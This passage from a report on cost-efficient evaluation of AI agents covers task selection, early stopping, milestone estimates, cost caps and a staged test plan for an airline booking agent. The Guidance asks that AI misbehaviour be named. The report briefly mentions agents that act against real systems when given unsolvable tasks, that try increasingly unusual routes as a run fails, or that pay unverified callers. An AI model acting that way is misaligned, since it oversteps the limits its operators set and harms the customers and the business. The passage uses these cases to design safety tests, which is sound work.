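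A rough ranking needs much less testing. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, ran eight agents on every task in each of three rounds. An agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only closely ranked agents in the middle swapped places. If the airline wants to reject a clearly worse agent, one round may be enough.

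### Testing on fewer tasks

An evaluator can also save money by running only the most informative tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping the tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. In a standard model of test questions, the information in a task is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is highest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%.

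The filter removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and kept the rankings largely intact. Ndzomga tested it and several other selection methods on agents that weren't used to select the tasks, including some with unfamiliar scaffolds. The best method for each benchmark still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Predictions of the agents' scores were much worse, and the share of the variation in scores that they explained fell from 90% under the easiest conditions to 65% with unfamiliar scaffolds.

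The savings depend on how much the benchmark costs to run. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the filter cuts 50 tasks to 28 and saves about $10 per agent. On the website benchmark, it saves about $189. The evaluator first has to run five to ten agents on every task to find out which tasks are of middling difficulty. Ndzomga advises against the method when only a few more agents will be tested, or when somebody needs to know how good an agent is in absolute terms.

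### Random samples

Drawing tasks at random requires no past results, but Ndzomga considers a random sample too variable to rely on. On the airline tasks, rankings from random subsets had an average correlation of 0.86 with the full ranking. The correlation was 0.71 for the worst random subset and 0.94 for the filter.

Other evidence is more favourable to random sampling. Earlier research cited in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) found that random sampling remains a strong baseline, particularly for systems unlike those tested before. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared BestRand, a method that stays close to random sampling, with methods that learn which tasks to keep. BestRand had its biggest advantage when results from only a few past models were available, and it stayed competitive when there were results from hundreds or thousands.

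Ranking agents and estimating their scores require different tasks, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. A random sample of tasks can put two similar agents in the wrong order, but its average is an unbiased estimate of the score on all tasks, and the variance formula gives its likely error. The average on tasks of middling difficulty is usually far from the average on all tasks, so an evaluator has to predict the full score using past agents' results, which can fail when the new agent works differently from them.

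The airline mostly tests successive versions of one agent. According to *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), researchers usually calibrate test-selection methods on many distinct models, so the published reductions in testing may not apply to the airline. Random sampling is the safer default until the airline has its own test results from past versions.

### Adding information about how agents work

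Guo and colleagues' method, DualViewEval, selects tasks using both the results of past agents and the way they worked. For each run, it records six process measures:

- the number of steps
- the share of tool calls that failed
- how evenly the agent divided its calls between reading, writing, checking and other work
- the share of calls that checked something
- whether the agent made a change when the task required one
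- how often it read before making a change and checked afterwards

The method then predicts a new agent's full score from its results on the selected tasks and its similarity to past agents. With 20 tasks, the average error ranged from 2.9 percentage points on Terminal-Bench to 6.3 on τ²-bench. With 60 tasks, it ranged from 1.7 to 3.4 points.

Guo and colleagues compared DualViewEval with five other ways of selecting tasks, but not with random sampling. By a rough calculation, if an agent solves 70% of SWE-bench Verified, its score on 20 random tasks would differ from its full score by about 8 points on average, compared with 3.7 for DualViewEval. If an agent passes 80% of τ²-bench's 114 customer service tasks, a random sample of 20 would be off by about 6.5 points, compared with 6.3 for DualViewEval. The method therefore seems valuable for coding but may add little for customer service,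 where the researchers had only 18 past agent configurations to learn from.

### Stopping a run early

Shi and colleagues save money by cutting individual runs short. Their software, EarlyEval, learns from past runs which patterns tend to precede success or failure. For example, an agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail. After each step, one classifier estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. If either estimate reaches a threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted result.

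The researchers trained and tested EarlyEval on more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks, each time leaving the agent whose results they wanted to predict out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified with a threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly. This saved 26% of the steps and shifted an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 saved 63% of the steps but shifted scores by 4.1 points. Across the three benchmarks, the recommended settings saved 13–26% of steps and shifted scores by about one to two points.

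Predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. For agents with unfamiliar scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, only 69% of success predictions were correct at the recommended setting. An evaluator can use the failure classifier alone, which provides most of the savings on two of the three benchmarks.

Neither classifier is suitable for tests of conduct. Suppose the booking agent has moved the passenger to the right flight and refunded €80 for her bag. A classifier may stop the run as a success at the seventh call, although the agent would have paid the same refund again at the ninth. A run that is bound to fail can also become more dangerous towards the end, as the agent tries increasingly unusual ways to finish. In the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, some of the agents that acted against real systems had been given tasks they couldn't solve by the intended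 route.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that ends the whole evaluation once the data are sufficient. The airline can do something similar with simple rules, such as dropping an agent after its second payment to an unverified caller. It should set these rules before the test, because if it checks the score after every batch and stops when the result looks good, the reported score will tend to be too high.

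### Why milestones give poor estimates

When an agent rarely completes a task, an evaluator can split it into milestones and test each one separately. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing the first half of a task and then a 5% chance of completing the second, for an overall chance of 0.5%. There is a 61% chance that 100 complete runs would produce no successes. If the evaluator instead runs each half 100 times, starting the second half from a completed first half, she will see about ten successes in the first half and five in the second. Multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate near 0.5%.

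This works only if every successful run passes through the milestones in order. Agents often skip a step, change the order or find another route, and the milestone estimate leaves those successes out. If any route to the result counts as success, the estimate therefore tends to be too low, and its confidence interval can exclude the true success rate.

This error is especially a problem when the "success" is harmful. An evaluator might estimate how often the booking agent pays a stranger by multiplying the chance that it accepts a false identity by the chance that it then changes the card. That would miss runs in which the agent sends the stranger a travel voucher instead. The airline can use milestones to find where an agent gets stuck, but it shouldn't use them to show that a danger is small.

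### Choosing an agent under a cost cap

Comparisons between agents should also include what each agent costs to run, because spending more per task can raise a score without a better design. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tested elaborate coding agents against simple alternatives on 164 short programming problems. One alternative called the same model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much as this alternative.

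The models are now old, but comparisons between agents still need this control. For the airline, it means giving each agent the same spending limit per request or reporting cost next to the score.

Srinivasan and Menzies examined what a buyer can learn from HAL's published runs. On 48 coding tasks, the best agent cost $170.78 to run. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, a difference in score that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across seven benchmarks, they listed the agents whose accuracy no cheaper agent matched, and compared each with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the gain in accuracy was not significant.

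Small benchmarks make this almost unavoidable. Suppose two agents get different results on m tasks, and the same agent wins every time. If the agents were equally good, a result this one-sided would have a probability of

2 × (1/2)^m.

If two equally good agents attempt the same tasks, the chance that one of them wins every task on which their results differ is 6.3% for five such tasks and 3.1% for six. The results must therefore differ on at least six tasks to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the smallest detectable gap on n tasks is 6/n. For the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, that is 12 percentage points. In practice each agent wins some tasks, so the true gap would have to be about 30 points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a result isn't significant, the test was too small to tell whether the agents are equally good.

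### Dropping the weaker half

Successive halving was usually the cheapest way to choose an agent in Srinivasan and Menzies's experiments. The evaluator gives every agent the same small budget, drops the lower-scoring half, and shares the next budget among the rest. For example, the airline could start with eight agents and 100 runs each, then give the best four another 200 runs each and the best two another 400 each. This would cost €960 and give each finalist 700 runs in total, while giving all eight agents 700 runs would cost €2,240.

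Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving by replaying HAL's saved results. They counted a choice as good if the agent was affordable and not significantly less accurate than the best affordable one. On the coding tasks, successive halving made a good choice 80% of the time after spending $354, 6.6% of the $5,400 cost of a full test.

For that figure, the software was given the cost of each run in advance, which an evaluator normally doesn't know. Without that information, the method was cheapest on only four of seven benchmarks. The figure also depends on a definition of a good choice that is generous on small benchmarks, where few differences are significant. With a quarter of the full budget, the method found the most accurate affordable coding agent 60.5% of the time, although its choices were on average only 1.4 points worse than the best one.

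Dropping the least accurate agents can also remove the safest one, especially if the grader gives no credit for handing doubtful refunds to the clerk. The airline should therefore apply its conduct rules before it compares accuracy.

Evaluators should estimate costs from a separate sample of tasks, because difficult tasks cost more. The coding tasks that agents usually failed cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. An evaluator who tested only those medium tasks would underestimate the cost of the whole benchmark by about 20%. Published costs can also be wrong. HAL's leaderboard listed one run at $1,789.67, but Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated it as $180.13. The software had probably counted some tokens twice. The typical listed cost was accurate, but the airline should still check its own bills.

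### Rankings are cheaper than evidence about risk

Most of these savings work well for ranking agents, but the best of three agents may still be too dangerous to use. To decide whether an agent may pay refunds without a clerk, the airline needs to know how often and how badly it fails.

Removing easy tasks makes this problem worse. Suppose the booking agent handles simple cancellations correctly in 99.5% of runs and cancels every booking on the flight in the other 0.5%. A full test with 200 runs of such tasks has a 63% chance of showing this failure at least once. A filter that keeps only tasks with pass rates of 30–70% removes all of these tasks, so the chance falls to zero. Under the formula p(1 − p), a task with a 99.5% pass rate carries only 2% as much information as one with a 50% pass rate, because the formula doesn't account for how much harm a failure does.

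A better allocation for risk includes the loss. To estimate expected harm as precisely as possible, the evaluator should divide the runs among kinds of requests in proportion to

share of requests × loss per failure × √[p(1 − p)],

where p is now a first guess at the failure rate. In this illustrative case, ordinary refunds make up half of all requests, and group cancellations make up 1 in 1,000.

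| | Share of requests | Guessed failure rate | Loss per failure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 50% | 2% | €30 | 2.1 |
| Group cancellations | 0.1% | 0.1% | €60,000 | 1.9 |

Group cancellations should therefore get nearly half of the runs divided between these two kinds of request, even though the airline would expect only one group cancellation in a random sample of 1,000 requests. The weights depend on guesses, and a guess of zero would give the most dangerous requests no runs, so each kind needs a minimum number of runs.

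*Knowing When to Stop* also points out that methods for selecting tasks usually need past results for every task. Those results may not exist for safety-critical tasks, which need comprehensive coverage anyway.

### A staged test for the booking agent

The airline can combine these methods by testing broadly and cheaply first, then adding repetitions and human grading where errors are expensive. The costs below again assume €0.40 per run and €5 for each run a person reads.

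| Stage | Runs | Cost of runs | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: three agents, 20 tasks once each, all logs read | 60 | €24 | €300 |
| Broad screen: three agents, 500 tasks once each | 1,500 | €600 | – |
| Repetitions: two agents, 100 tasks, five runs in each of two conditions | 2,000 | €800 | – |
| Risky situations: one agent, five situations, 300 runs each | 1,500 | €600 | – |
| Human grading: 200 selected runs | – | – | €1,000 |
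| Total | 5,060 | €2,024 | €1,300 |

The total is €3,324, compared with €81,000 for running and hand-grading all 15,000 runs in the full design.

The *pilot* checks the test itself. Someone reads every log and looks for leaked answers, broken tools and tasks that no agent could solve.

For the *broad screen*, the airline draws 500 tasks at random from the kinds of requests it receives. A program compares databases and checks the most important rules, such as the identity check. The standard error is about 1.3 points for each agent, so the screen can reveal a clearly worse agent but not a one-point difference. Someone should read every run in which an agent broke a serious rule before the airline decides whether to keep that agent.

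The *repetitions* show whether the remaining agents fail predictably. Half of the 100 tasks are a new random sample, and the other half involve actions where mistakes are expensive, such as large refunds and new payment cards. Each agent runs the tasks both with a clerk on duty and with the clerk away. The airline should report the two halves separately, since only the random half resembles its ordinary work. It should also take the winner's accuracy from the new random tasks, because an agent that wins a screen has usually had some luck and its first score is likely to be too high.

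The *risky situations* are those where a failure would be severe, such as group cancellations or a payment service that times out. Evaluators do not stop testing these situations early. If 300 runs of one situation, each with a different booking, produce no failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate in that situation.

*Human grading* comes last because it costs the most per run. The clerk reads the runs that a program or model judge flagged for a serious breach, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what the automated graders miss. If the airline plans to rely on the clerk's approvals, it also has to plant errors and measure how many she catches, which takes weeks but adds little to the cost.

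The airline doesn't have to repeat every test when a new version of the agent arrives. Once it has enough past results to identify tasks of medium difficulty, it can compare the new version with the old one on those. It should still run all the tests of risky situations, because a change to the prompt that improves refunds can break cancellations. Before replacing the old version, the airline also needs to test the new one on a fresh random sample of tasks to estimate its accuracy.

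Whether the test is worth €3,324 depends on how many requests the agent will handle. At 1,000 requests a day and €30 per wrong refund, an agent with a wrong-refund rate one percentage point lower saves €300 a day. If the test leads the airline to choose that agent, it pays for itself in under two weeks. At ten requests a day, the test would take about three years to pay for itself, and having the clerk check every refund would probably be cheaper.
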